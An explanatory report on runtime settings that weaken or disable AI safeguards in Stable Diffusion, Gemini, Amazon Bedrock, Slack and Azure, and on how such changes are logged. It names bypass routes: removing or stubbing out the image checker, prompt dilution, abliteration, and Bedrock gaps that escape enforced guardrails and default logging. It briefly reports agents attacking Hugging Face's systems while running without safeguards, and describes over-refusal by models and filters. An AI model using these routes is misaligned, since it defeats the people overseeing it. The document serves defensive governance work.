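# Runtime settings that switch off AI safeguards: who controls them, how they are recorded, and what they do to safety claims

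## What a runtime safety setting is and why it exists

A runtime safety setting is a value that an AI system reads while running and that strengthens, weakens or switches off one of its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, blocks or detects harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter that blocks sexual images or a rule that a person must approve each command before a program runs it. Changing the setting does not require a new model or software release. It may take only one extra word in a request or a tick in an administrator's console. Engineers call an on/off setting a flag or a toggle.

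Image generators, chatbots, coding tools and cloud platforms all have settings that turn off safeguards, mostly for ordinary reasons. These settings complicate safety claims because a company can truthfully say that its product has a filter while the filter is off for part of the traffic. Anyone who relies on the claim needs to know who can turn the filter off and whether anybody would notice.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

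Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, has one of the simplest of these switches. Its developers released the model for anyone to download in August 2022. Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes a safety classifier "included by default in the overall software package", with parameters that users can readily adjust, and a licence that makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Programmers can load the model through diffusers, a free code library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. In that library, the classifier is called the safety checker.

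Nobody had documented how it worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, pieced it together from the source code. The model makes the picture first. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, then converts the finished picture into a long list of numbers, an embedding. The checker compares this embedding with 17 stored ones, each of which stands for a forbidden concept, using cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two such lists point in the same direction. Each concept has its own threshold, and for each the code computes:

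score = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the code replaces the whole image with black. The adjustment added to each score is normally zero. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reproduces the line that sets it, along with the programmers' comment that a higher value makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images. The code automatically raises the adjustment to 0.01 when a picture resembles one of three "special care" concepts. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.200, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 would normally score −0.005 and pass, but the higher adjustment would raise its score to 0.005 and the code would black it out.

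The developers published the concepts only as numbers and said this was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP until the numbers matched. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concern sex or nudity, and the three special-care concepts stand for depictions of children. The safety checker doesn't screen for violence or gore, and the researchers had no trouble generating pictures of people being killed.

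A programmer can leave out the safety checker by adding one argument, `safety_checker=None`, when loading the model. A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion thread for a fast.ai programming course, described this as a simpler method that had arrived the day before with version 0.5.1 of diffusers, and asked readers to keep it to research and out of anything public-facing. The library logs a warning, and the program continues. The warning's text, preserved in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a version of the code for another machine-learning framework, includes a reminder of the licence, a request not to expose unfiltered results in public services, and a statement that Hugging Face and the diffusers team "strongly recommend to keep the safety filter enabled in all public facing circumstances". The output also has a field that normally marks each image as probably explicit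 or not. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, its value is `None` if no check took place.

Only the user can control any of this on their own machine. The model and the library are files on a disk, and Hugging Face's *Installation* guide explains how to run them offline. The library sends usage data when it fetches a model from Hugging Face's site, but the user can turn this off. The guide lists the data sent as only software versions, the model or pipeline requested and the location of the file. If Hugging Face removed the argument, users could still edit the code. That leaves advice and law. Hugging Face's *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines* encourage safe deployment and point to licences that restrict certain uses.

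When a company runs the model on its own computers, however, it controls the safety setting and can refuse to give users that control. *Safety checking*, a help page from the model-hosting company Replicate, says that the company enables the checker for images that people generate through its website with two popular model families. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes filters on prompts and outputs in the company's own applications.

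### One request through a hosted system

The provider and the deployer share control of a hosted system. The provider is the company that offers the model, or the cloud company that hosts it. The deployer is the organisation that builds the model into a product or uses it in its work. Suppose a law firm, the deployer, gives its staff an assistant that runs on a provider's language model. A paralegal pastes in a witness statement about a sexual assault and asks for a summary in date order.

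The software inserts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by the deployer, before the paralegal's words. The firm can use it to explain that its users are legal professionals and that their documents describe violence, and it can change the text in seconds. The explanation may well make the model more forthcoming. But the model processes the system prompt as text and responds as it was trained to, so the firm cannot rely on an instruction to override a refusal. The instruction also has no effect on the filters, which are separate programs.

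The request then passes through an input filter, which is a content filter applied to prompts. A content filter is a classifier, separate from the main model, that scores prompts or responses for harm and blocks those above a threshold. A setting can move the threshold, drop a category of harm or remove the filter. Google, for example, lets developers choose filter levels for its Gemini models. Turning off the input filter lets the witness statement reach the model but does not determine how the model responds.

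Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes the large numbers of workers who show them when and how. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and filter settings don't alter those weights. In May 2025, a developer had trouble with a new preview version of Gemini in an app where survivors of sexual violence tell their stories. The app had worked well on an earlier Gemini model. "Even with every filter disabled, the model won't talk to them anymore", he wrote in *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a post on Google's developer forum. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* identifies him as Jack Darcy of Brisbane and interprets the update as having made the filter settings unusable. It is at least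 as plausible that the filters were off and the new model's training made it refuse more. One developer's complaint isn't enough to establish which explanation is right, but in either case he could not restore the old behaviour with the settings Google gave him.

A provider, unlike a deployer, can get around this by keeping a second version of the model that refuses less and using a setting to select which version answers. The setting doesn't change the weights of either version.

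Once the model has written its summary, an output filter scores it before the paralegal reads it, which can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a filter that examines the request and the answer together. When people tried to break it by hand, it cut their successes by more than half, but it also needed 50% more computing. Anthropic's engineers therefore added a first classifier that uses less computing, screens every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage takes some extra computing time, but the user never learns of it. The thresholds for flagging an exchange are the kind of value that a provider can keep adjustable. Turning off the output filter lets through whatever the model produces, but the model can still refuse to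 produce something.

If the assistant can also take actions, such as e-mailing the summary to the other side's lawyers, the software may first ask the paralegal for approval. A flag can skip this permission prompt, so the action goes ahead without a person approving it. The flag does not give the assistant access to any additional accounts or files.

The last safeguard is abuse monitoring, in which the provider stores and reviews traffic to detect misuse, during use or afterwards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a mixture of automated classifiers and human review, and a safeguards plan from Anthropic adds more powerful classifiers that search for jailbreak attempts offline, after the conversation. If a setting switched monitoring off, the paralegal would notice nothing, because the filters would still block and the model would still refuse. But an investigator who wanted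 to know weeks later what somebody did with the assistant would find that the provider had never kept the text, and switching monitoring back on would not recover it.

OpenAI arranges its protections in much the same way. *Path to Astra*, the company's account of how it prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release in September 2026, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats. Having several layers means that if one fails or is off, the others can still work. How much protection a single switch removes therefore depends on what else covers the same harm. The image model Stable Diffusion has no trained refusals, so a user who left out the checker left out the only technical barrier.

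### Scope and defaults

A setting's scope is how much traffic it applies to. In hosted systems, that may be a single request, a project or workspace, a whole organisation, or every user of the service. A narrow scope limits the damage from a mistake, but it also spreads the decision over thousands of requests that no manager will review individually. Few people can change a service-wide setting, but a mistake in one affects every user.

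The documented scope of a setting can understate how many people it affects. `safety_checker=None` applies to one loaded copy of one model, but if that copy runs behind a public website, the setting affects every visitor's images. This is presumably why the library's warning focuses on public services.

The default is the state that applies when nobody has set a value, and it is fail-safe if it keeps the safeguard on. Stable Diffusion's original default was fail-safe, since the checker came with the model and a programmer had to take it out. Diffusers also has a second setting, `requires_safety_checker`, which is true by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation. The code logs a warning only if this setting is true and the checker is missing, so anyone who removes the checker and sets this to false gets no filter and no warning.

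With Stable Diffusion 2, something close to that became normal. On 24 November 2022, patrickvonplaten (2022) proposed and merged *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, a change of a few lines to the model's files on Hugging Face, with no description beyond the title. Users of the next version, 2.1, had to add the filter themselves, and forum members share code for doing so in *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* There may have been a sound reason for this. Stability AI says that it removes unsafe images from the training data of the versions it develops alone, and Rando and colleagues had argued that this is likely to prevent far more misuse than any output filter. Still, a programmer who never thought about safety and used the same code for both versions lost the filter when moving from the old version to the new one.

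### Settings, releases, weight edits and jailbreaks

Safety behaviour can also change without any setting being involved, most obviously when the provider releases a new model or new software. Darcy's trouble with Gemini began this way, when the model changed but his settings did not. Deployers can at least see from a new model's name that they have something to test again, whereas the product's name stays the same when a setting changes.

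If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can edit them to remove the trained refusals, and a technique called abliteration has made this easy. WXXI News counts more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, in The Irish Times, reports that the Financial Times used a free tool called Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware. The edited model refuses less, and people copy and share it. The original developer cannot restore the refusals in those copies or, because they run on private computers, see what people ask them. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". The technique does not easily work on ChatGPT or Claude, because outsiders do not have their weights. Safeguards on those systems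 are much more likely to be switched off through a setting the provider controls.

A jailbreak is a request worded to get past safeguards that are fully on, without changing the model's weights or settings. WXXI News mentions harmful requests written as poems. Rando and colleagues found a jailbreak for the Stable Diffusion checker that needed hardly any skill. A plain request for a nude picture usually triggered the checker, but when they put the nude figure on a billboard above a street, about half the results got through because the extra scenery moved the image's embedding away from the forbidden concepts. They called this prompt dilution.

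The distinction between switching off a safeguard and jailbreaking it matters when reading the evidence afterwards. A perfect record of the settings would show nothing unusual during a jailbreak, and a filter that withstood a thousand jailbreak attempts in testing doesn't protect a request for which it was switched off. The distinction is less clear on a user's own machine, where the user can also edit the code. In *NSFW for chest xrays*, a Hugging Face discussion, a participant who could not find the official argument for disabling the checker replaced the checking function with one that approves every image. This changed the code rather than the setting, but the result was the same.

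### Why the switches exist

The most common complaint about filters is that they block harmless things. The chest X-ray discussion began after the Stable Diffusion checker flagged medical images as pornographic, and another user there reported the same problem with the example prompt from the instructions, an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. Boykis had a picture of a dolphin blocked. When Rando and colleagues requested a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It never blocked the same prompt with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), a research paper on making the model's output less offensive, rejects the checker for measurement because of its high false positive rate but accepts it as a way to warn users.

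Better filters make fewer mistakes, but at scale even a low error rate affects many requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier system of the same type refused 0.38% of production traffic, roughly one request in 260, and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use in practice. If the errors fall mostly on one hospital or law firm, a provider can adjust the filter for that customer without changing it for others.

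Some jobs involve handling harmful text. A moderator who wants a model to sort threats from insults has to show it the threats, so a filter that blocks them prevents the work. Lawyers, police officers and people who run victim support services are in a similar position. Many of them need finer control than an off switch, but if that is the only option, they have to turn the safeguard off completely. Lightrun's *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array* reposts a feature request in which a developer pointed out that diffusers let users only turn its safety checker on or off. The developer wanted the checker to keep flagging explicit images without blacking them out, so that a website could hide them behind a click-through notice. A Hugging Face employee agreed and explained that the company had lacked the engineers to build it.

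Defensive security is a harder case because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. A company would want to do the same to its own software before a criminal does. Filtering based only on text cannot distinguish defenders from attackers, so providers consider who the customer is. Under Anthropic's plan, for example, some users get models without the classifiers' restrictions.

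Testers also need filters off, because testing a model's capabilities behind a filter mostly measures the filter. Testing without filters carries risks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were running without production safeguards, as part of the company's testing procedure, when they attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

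The last reason is that filters have bugs, and engineers need to be able to undo a faulty update quickly. For example, an update might suddenly block every X-ray at a hospital on a Friday evening. If the threshold is a runtime setting, an engineer can restore the old value and repair the filter on Monday. Otherwise, the hospital has to wait for a new software release.

The same mechanism can strengthen safeguards just as quickly. Anthropic says that before one launch it built in the option to disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. It doesn't say how quickly this takes effect, but where servers check a setting on every request, a change applies from the next request after it reaches them. A provider that learns of a new attack can tighten a threshold or shut off a tool within minutes, whereas retraining the model would take far longer. Abolishing runtime settings would also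 remove this way of responding quickly.

### Four questions for every setting

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, objects to the whole arrangement because, as he told WXXI News, a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Who controls the switch matters a good deal, whether or not one agrees with his remedy. The answers to four questions show who controls a setting, along with the other facts on which its safety depends.

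1. What does the setting change? The answer names the layer, the kinds of harm that layer covered, the scope, and the safeguards that stay on.
2. Who decides? It may be the provider, the deployer, a single user or a program acting for one of them, with or without anyone's approval.
3. What record does the change leave? The best is an audit log, a protected record of who changed the setting, when, and from what value to what value. A warning that scrolls past on one person's screen is close to the worst.
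4. What is the default? This covers the new customer who has never opened the settings page, and also the moment when the system cannot read the stored value and has to fall back on something.

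## Google Gemini and Amazon Bedrock: filters chosen in each request

Google and Amazon both let a developer choose content filters request by request. A program that uses one of Google's Gemini models can send safety settings with the prompt, and they apply only to that request. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several companies, the program names an existing set of filters. On both services, a programmer at the deployer can run one request with filters and the next without them, usually without asking the provider, whereas Microsoft requires approval first.

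### How Gemini's filters score a response

Google offers Gemini through a developer service, the Gemini API, and through its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists four categories of harm that customers can adjust:

- Hate speech covers negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes.
- Harassment covers threats, intimidation, bullying and abuse aimed at another person.
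- Sexually explicit content covers references to sexual acts and other lewd material.
- Dangerous content covers anything that promotes or gives access to harmful goods, services and activities.

In each category, the filter gives a response two scores between 0 and 1. The probability score is how likely the response is to be harmful in that way, and the severity score is how bad the harm would be. The filter sorts each score into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high. One response can score higher than another on probability but lower on severity. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for the developer service, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability score, although many people would consider the second more severe.

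The developer sets a threshold for each category. `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE` is the strictest, followed by `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` and `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`. On the cloud service, the filter normally uses a method called `SEVERITY`, which compares both the probability and severity scores with the threshold and blocks the response if either one reaches it. The alternative, `PROBABILITY`, ignores severity.

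In one of Google Cloud's sample outputs, the filter gave a response a high probability score for dangerous content (0.95) and a medium severity score (0.43). At `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE` and `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE`, both scores reach the threshold, so the filter blocks the response. At `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, only the probability score reaches the threshold, but one score is enough to block the response. The response reaches the user only if the developer has turned off blocking altogether.

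The choice of threshold matters more in doubtful cases. Google's sample code includes an instruction to be as mean as possible and a request for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. In one sample result, the answer scores medium for harassment on both scales, and the filter blocks it at the strictest threshold. The answer seems unlikely to hurt anyone, and it would get through at `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`.

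The table applies Google Cloud's rules to both of these responses and to a hypothetical one with a low probability score and a high severity score.

| Threshold | High probability, medium severity | Medium probability, medium severity | Low probability, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE` | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks, but lets through if the method is `PROBABILITY` |
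| `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` | Blocks | Lets through | Blocks, but lets through if the method is `PROBABILITY` |
| `BLOCK_NONE` | Lets through, returns scores | Lets through, returns scores | Lets through, returns scores |
| `OFF` | Lets through, no scores | Lets through, no scores | Lets through, no scores |

The last column matters because Google's services don't all use the same method. The developer service filters by probability alone, and so does the Google Cloud console, the web page where customers can try out prompts. A developer who moves a program from the cloud service to the developer service and keeps the same thresholds may therefore get a weaker filter, which lets through some responses that the cloud service blocked for their severity.

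The numerical scores are also hard to compare. In Google Cloud's samples, a severity score of 0.28 for hate speech counts as low, while 0.22 for harassment counts as medium. The cut-offs evidently vary by category or by model, so a deployer that keeps the scores should keep the levels too. Results can also change when a deployer moves to a new model, because Google may update the adjustable filter for future models, though it doesn't change the filter for models already released.

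### Off by default

These filters are off unless the developer turns them on. The default is `OFF` on Google Cloud for Gemini 2.5 Flash and every later model, and on the developer service from Gemini 2.5 onward. In the developer guide, Google attributes this default to "the model's inherent safety". Google also says there that the model's default behaviour covers most uses and that developers should adjust the settings only if their application consistently requires it.

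This has some merit, since Jack Darcy's app for trauma survivors still ran into refusals with every filter off. But Google Cloud warns that its models can produce harmful responses, "especially when they're explicitly prompted", which is when a second layer is most useful. With the filters off, a jailbreak that gets past the model's training meets no further check on hate speech, harassment, adult sexual content or dangerous activities.

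Google has a separate classifier that looks for jailbreak attempts in prompts. On the cloud service it is also off by default, and the developer has to set a threshold to turn it on. Even `BLOCK_NONE` turns it on, and the classifier can then detect a jailbreak attempt without blocking it.

Google's documentation has been inconsistent about the default. Copies of the Google Cloud page from June and late July 2026 both give `OFF` as the default in the list of thresholds, but `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` in the instructions for sending requests directly over the web. The console also defaults to off, and the developer guide gives the same default, so the medium threshold is probably left over from older models. A developer who read only the instructions for web requests would think a medium filter was running when there was none. Setting a threshold for every category in every request avoids the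 problem.

Developers cannot turn off some filters. Google Cloud always blocks child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information, and it reports these blocks under separate codes so that developers can distinguish them from blocks made by adjustable filters. On the developer service, Google also always blocks content that endangers children.

### Why `OFF` leaves less evidence than `BLOCK_NONE`

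`OFF` and `BLOCK_NONE` let the same text through, but `BLOCK_NONE` still returns the scores. With `OFF`, Google returns no safety metadata at all.

Suppose a company runs a homework helper for teenagers, and a parent complains that three weeks ago it gave her son instructions for something dangerous. If the company used `BLOCK_NONE` and stored the scores, it can look up the answer, see how Google's filter rated it, and count how many other answers got the same rating. If it used `OFF`, there were no scores to store. The company may still have the text and can run it through another classifier, but that doesn't show how Google's filter would have rated it at the time. Sending the prompt again isn't much better, because the model may write a different answer.

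Developers can also use the scores to choose a threshold before anything goes wrong. They can collect scores for a month, count how many answers each threshold would have blocked, and read a sample of those answers. This is a much better way to decide that a filter is unnecessary than ruling it out without ever running it.

Yet `BLOCK_NONE` is harder to get than `OFF`. Google Cloud describes it as a restricted field that isn't available to all users in generally released models, while anyone can use `OFF`, and most people who use `OFF` probably never chose it. The developer service doesn't list `BLOCK_NONE` among its thresholds. The restriction is backwards from a safety point of view, because `BLOCK_NONE` allows no more harmful text than `OFF` and leaves more evidence. A cloud customer without access to `BLOCK_NONE` can set `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` and store the scores, but then loses the responses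 with a high score.

The thresholds are part of the request, so a deployer that logs its requests in full can later prove which filters it asked for. If the program didn't send any thresholds, the log contains nothing about them, and an investigator has to work out the default for that model on that date.

### Bedrock's separate guardrails

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs Bedrock and calls its filters Guardrails. A customer creates a guardrail once and can then use it in many applications. It can include content filters, banned topics, word lists, filters for personal information and checks on whether an answer sticks to its source material. Each guardrail has an ID and a version, and a program applies it by specifying both in the call to the model. In AWS's *Inference using Chat Completions API*, this takes two extra lines in the request's headers.

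If the program leaves out those lines and no administrator has made the guardrail compulsory, Bedrock runs the model without it, leaving only the model's trained refusals. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, warns in *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* that callers can bypass guardrails this way. This can also happen by accident, because AWS's simplest code examples don't include a guardrail, and a new developer who copies one gets a working assistant and no error message.

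A company can control who edits a guardrail. AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes one set of permissions for creating, changing and deleting guardrails and another for calling a model with one. If the security team keeps the first set and gives developers only the second, developers can't weaken the guardrail, but they can still leave it out of a request.

AWS doesn't let anyone change a numbered guardrail version after it is created. But a program can instead name the working copy, `DRAFT`, as one of AWS's examples does. If someone then loosens a filter in the draft, the program runs with the looser filter even though its code hasn't changed.

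### Making a guardrail compulsory

AWS has two ways to stop developers from leaving out a guardrail. The older one uses access policies, the rules that determine what each user or program may do in an AWS account. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that an administrator can add to these rules. Bedrock then rejects any call that doesn't use the required guardrail, so a developer who forgot the two lines gets an error and has to fix the code.

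This works only if every rule that permits model calls has the condition. Datadog tests for rules that lack it, including broad ones that permit all Bedrock actions or all actions. The broad rules are easy to overlook because they don't mention calling a model.

In April 2026, AWS released a newer method, central enforcement, for general use (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*). An administrator chooses a guardrail for one account or for a whole organisation, AWS's term for a group of accounts under common management. Bedrock then applies it to calls whether or not they name a guardrail, so developers don't have to change their programs.

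Central enforcement in Amazon Bedrock sets a minimum level of protection that developers can add to but can't reduce. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a request can be subject to an organisation's guardrail, an account's guardrail and one that the developer has named. Bedrock applies all three, and where they overlap, the strictest control applies. By default, AWS also refuses to delete a guardrail that an enforcement rule is using.

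This could be a nuisance for the law firm that summarises witness statements. If the firm's central guardrail blocks descriptions of violence, the litigation team's developer cannot loosen it. However, an administrator can give that team's account a different policy without changing the policy for other accounts.

### Gaps in Bedrock's enforcement

Central enforcement has exceptions, although AWS describes it as applying to "every model invocation with Amazon Bedrock". The largest exception is for requests sent to `bedrock-mantle`, one of Bedrock's two endpoints (the web addresses that accept requests). AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists Guardrails as supported on the other endpoint, `bedrock-runtime`, but not on `bedrock-mantle`. Developers building assistants that take actions have a good reason to use `bedrock-mantle`, because some models are available only there, as are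 web search and other tools that run on AWS's servers.

In early August 2026, AWS recommended `bedrock-mantle` "whenever possible" in its guide to the Chat Completions API. By 22 August, it recommended `bedrock-runtime` for new applications in its endpoints guide and told existing users of `bedrock-mantle` that they didn't need to change. Anyone who followed the earlier advice may have a program on `bedrock-mantle`, which lacks Guardrails. The endpoints guide doesn't specify whether calls there fail or go through unchecked when an organisation has made a guardrail compulsory. An administrator would have to test this or deny developers access to that endpoint.

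The administrator also has to create the guardrail and set up enforcement separately in each region where AWS runs Bedrock, such as the eastern United States or Frankfurt. If a company has done so only in the regions it normally uses, the rule does not apply when a program calls a model in another region.

The administrator can also exempt models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* gives an example policy that exempts two embedding models, which convert text into numbers and don't write answers. Guardrails don't support embedding models, so Bedrock would return an error without the exemption. But the same list can exempt a chatbot, and a model on both the included and excluded lists is exempt.

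Callers can sometimes choose which parts of a prompt the guardrail checks by putting tags around them, for example to save the cost of checking a long document that the company has already approved. The administrator chooses whether the guardrail follows these tags. Under the default, `comprehensive`, it checks everything. Under `selective`, it checks only the tagged text, so a programmer could tag one harmless sentence and leave the rest of a message unchecked. If there are no tags, `selective` checks the whole conversation but none of the system prompt. AWS's example policy uses `selective` for system prompts, so an administrator who copies it may turn off that check without meaning to.

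AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also states that Guardrails don't cover reasoning content blocks, the intermediate working that some models produce before their answer. If an application shows this working to its users, they see text that the guardrail hasn't checked.

If an administrator enters the wrong guardrail identifier during setup, all Bedrock calls across the target organisation fail. This prevents unfiltered text from getting out, but it also stops every assistant in the company at once. AWS sensibly advises administrators to start with a few accounts.

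### What CloudTrail records

CloudTrail is AWS's log of who did what in an account. It divides activity into management events, which it records by default, and data events, which it records only if the customer asks and pays for them. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* classes ordinary model calls on `bedrock-runtime` as management events, while a guardrail's evaluation of the same call is a data event.

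AWS's sample record of a model call includes the user, time, IP address and model, but no guardrail. With default logging, an investigator can find out that an employee's program called a particular model at 21:58, but probably not whether a guardrail checked the text. AWS records changes to a guardrail by default, because they are management events, so deleting one leaves a clear record. If someone just omits the guardrail from a request, the record looks like that of any other call. GuardDuty, an optional AWS service that looks for suspicious activity, can raise an alert if, for example, a user logs in from a new location and removes guardrails, but this wouldn't help with a program that never used one.

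A customer that turns on data events gets much more detail. One sample record shows that a guardrail detected violence with high confidence and blocked it. If the program named no guardrail but a compulsory one ran, the record contains the word `ENFORCED` in place of an ID, so an investigator can tell whether the protection came from the developer or the administrator. But when several guardrails check the same text, the record doesn't link each finding to its guardrail, and AWS warns against guessing from the order.

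Customers are least likely to have a log of their model calls on `bedrock-mantle`, the endpoint where Guardrails don't work. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes even model calls there as data events, which CloudTrail doesn't record by default. The events also carry a different source name, so a company that searches its logs for the usual Bedrock name will miss them. Bedrock has a separate feature for logging model calls, but it doesn't cover `bedrock-mantle` either, according to an accepted answer on AWS's question forum under *bedrock mantle endpoint activity missing from cloudwatch model invocation logs*.

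### Slack's setting for every employee

Most office workers who use AI never see a request or a guardrail ID. They use a product that somebody else built on a model, and an administrator at their company may control the filters. Slack, the workplace messaging service, gives its administrators three choices for the AI features that respond to what users type, namely its Slackbot assistant, AI search and a tool that creates workflows from a description:

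- Default is intended to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity.
- Maximum adds filters against profiling employees, for example by performance or by protected characteristics.
- None removes these content safety filters.

With the filters set to None, Slack still blocks phishing links, checks the format of answers, gives the model safety instructions and tries to reduce prompt injection (hidden commands in text that the model reads). Slack keeps the filters on by default, unlike Google.

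Slack explains that companies may need to comply with their own policies or regional rules, or may find that the filters block legitimate work, such as searching for security information. An analyst searching for every message about a ransomware attack could well trigger a filter against illegal activity. But the setting covers a whole workspace or organisation, so if the administrator chooses None to help the analyst, the filters also go off for everyone else. Slack's instructions for making the change are a few clicks ending with Save, with no mention of a second approver, an expiry date or a log entry, though Slack may log the change.

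### Developers or administrators?

Developers know what each request is for, so they can choose filters to suit it. A programmer building a tool to sort abusive messages can turn off Gemini's harassment filter for that tool and keep the one for dangerous content, without affecting anyone else in the company. Slack's administrators have much less precise control. But a company with 200 applications has 200 places where someone may have forgotten a filter, and the hundreds of possible combinations of settings make testing harder. When a filter is off by default, nobody can tell from the outside whether a programmer decided against it or didn't know about it.

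When an administrator enforces a safeguard, it stays on even if someone forgets to include it in a request, and anyone who wants it off has to ask. A few people then make the decision, and their changes are easier to log. Each exception also takes someone's time.

Bedrock's central enforcement is the best of these arrangements for harms a company never wants to allow, because it sets a minimum for everyone, lets developers add to it and allows exceptions for single accounts. To rely on it, the company has to cover every region it uses, deal with `bedrock-mantle` and pay for data events. A company that uses Gemini can get some of the same protection by routing all requests through one internal program that sets the thresholds, if developers can't reach the model any other way.

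## Microsoft Azure: approval before filters and monitoring go off

Microsoft sells access to AI models, including models from OpenAI, Meta and xAI, through Foundry, a service on its Azure cloud platform. It now calls the content filters on these models "guardrails". Customers can loosen the filters without approval, much as they can with Gemini's, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn them off. Under a separate approval, Microsoft limits abuse monitoring by no longer storing prompts for it or having staff review them.

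### What any customer can change

Azure's main filters cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. In each category, classifiers rate text as safe, low, medium or high severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure by default blocks text rated medium or high in both prompts and responses. Any customer can choose to block low severity as well, or to block only high severity, and can set different thresholds for prompts and responses. The law firm that summarises witness statements could block only high severity in prompts, so that more of its statements reach the model. It would probably have to loosen the response filter too, since an accurate summary of a statement about an assault would include the violence.

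In its overview of guardrails, Microsoft labels the Low threshold "least restrictive" and the High threshold "most restrictive", which is backwards. Low filters content of low severity and above, while High filters only high-severity content. An administrator who picks High to be careful therefore gets the weakest filter available without approval.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the filter for violent text, but not to turn off the filter for jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get around the model's training. The jailbreak filter is on by default, while a related filter that looks for prompt injection in documents is off.

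Anyone with the right role in the customer's Azure account can easily change a model's guardrail. Microsoft applies a new guardrail as soon as that person assigns it. If they remove it, the model goes back to Microsoft's default guardrail, which customers can't edit, so removal is fail-safe. A program can also switch to another of the customer's guardrails for a single call by naming it in the `x-policy-id` request header. Azure returns an error if no guardrail has that name.

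An agent (an assistant that can use tools) can have its own guardrail, which completely replaces the guardrail of the model it runs on. An administrator who checks only the model's guardrail may be looking at one that isn't in use.

### Applying to turn the filters off

Customers need approval to turn off the filter in any of the four main categories. They need the same approval for "annotate only", a mode in which Azure rates the text and returns the ratings but blocks nothing. This mode resembles Gemini's `BLOCK_NONE`, except that it is no harder to get than turning the filter off.

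Microsoft accepts applications only from customers managed by one of its account teams or belonging to an eligible programme. Guardrails and abuse monitoring have separate forms. Applicants must select their intended use, and Microsoft says it replies in 5 to 10 business days, though some reviews take longer. The monitoring form has also asked companies to confirm that they have their own measures against misuse and to acknowledge the risks of turning monitoring off.

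The process can be slow and confusing. In *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, a post on Microsoft's question forum, 坂井 (2025) described applying for modified monitoring on 14 May and having no answer by 3 June. A moderator replied that only managed customers were eligible and suggested asking the sales team how to become one. But Microsoft says in its guide to the filters that nobody can currently become a managed customer. A small company that runs an app for trauma survivors could therefore have a good reason to turn off a filter but no way to apply.

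Microsoft approves a particular use, but the customer then receives "full control over content filtering configurations". The customer can create an unfiltered guardrail, and a programmer can select it for a single request without asking Microsoft again. Microsoft's instructions don't mention an expiry date for the approval or explain what would stop a customer from using the unfiltered guardrail for other work.

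Microsoft may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models before it lets a customer turn off abuse monitoring. It doesn't name the models or the criteria in its public explanation, so a customer planning to move to a newer model should ask whether its existing approval will still apply.

### How abuse monitoring works

Microsoft describes a process that starts with software and sometimes ends with a person reading the text:

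1. Classifiers look for harmful content in prompts and responses and rate its severity.
2. Other software looks for patterns in the customer's use. It considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise the score.
3. An AI model may review a sample of the flagged text to check the result. The monitoring system doesn't store text for this automated review.
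4. If the automated review isn't confident enough, or isn't available, a Microsoft employee may read the text. Azure keeps prompts and responses for this purpose, for up to 30 days.
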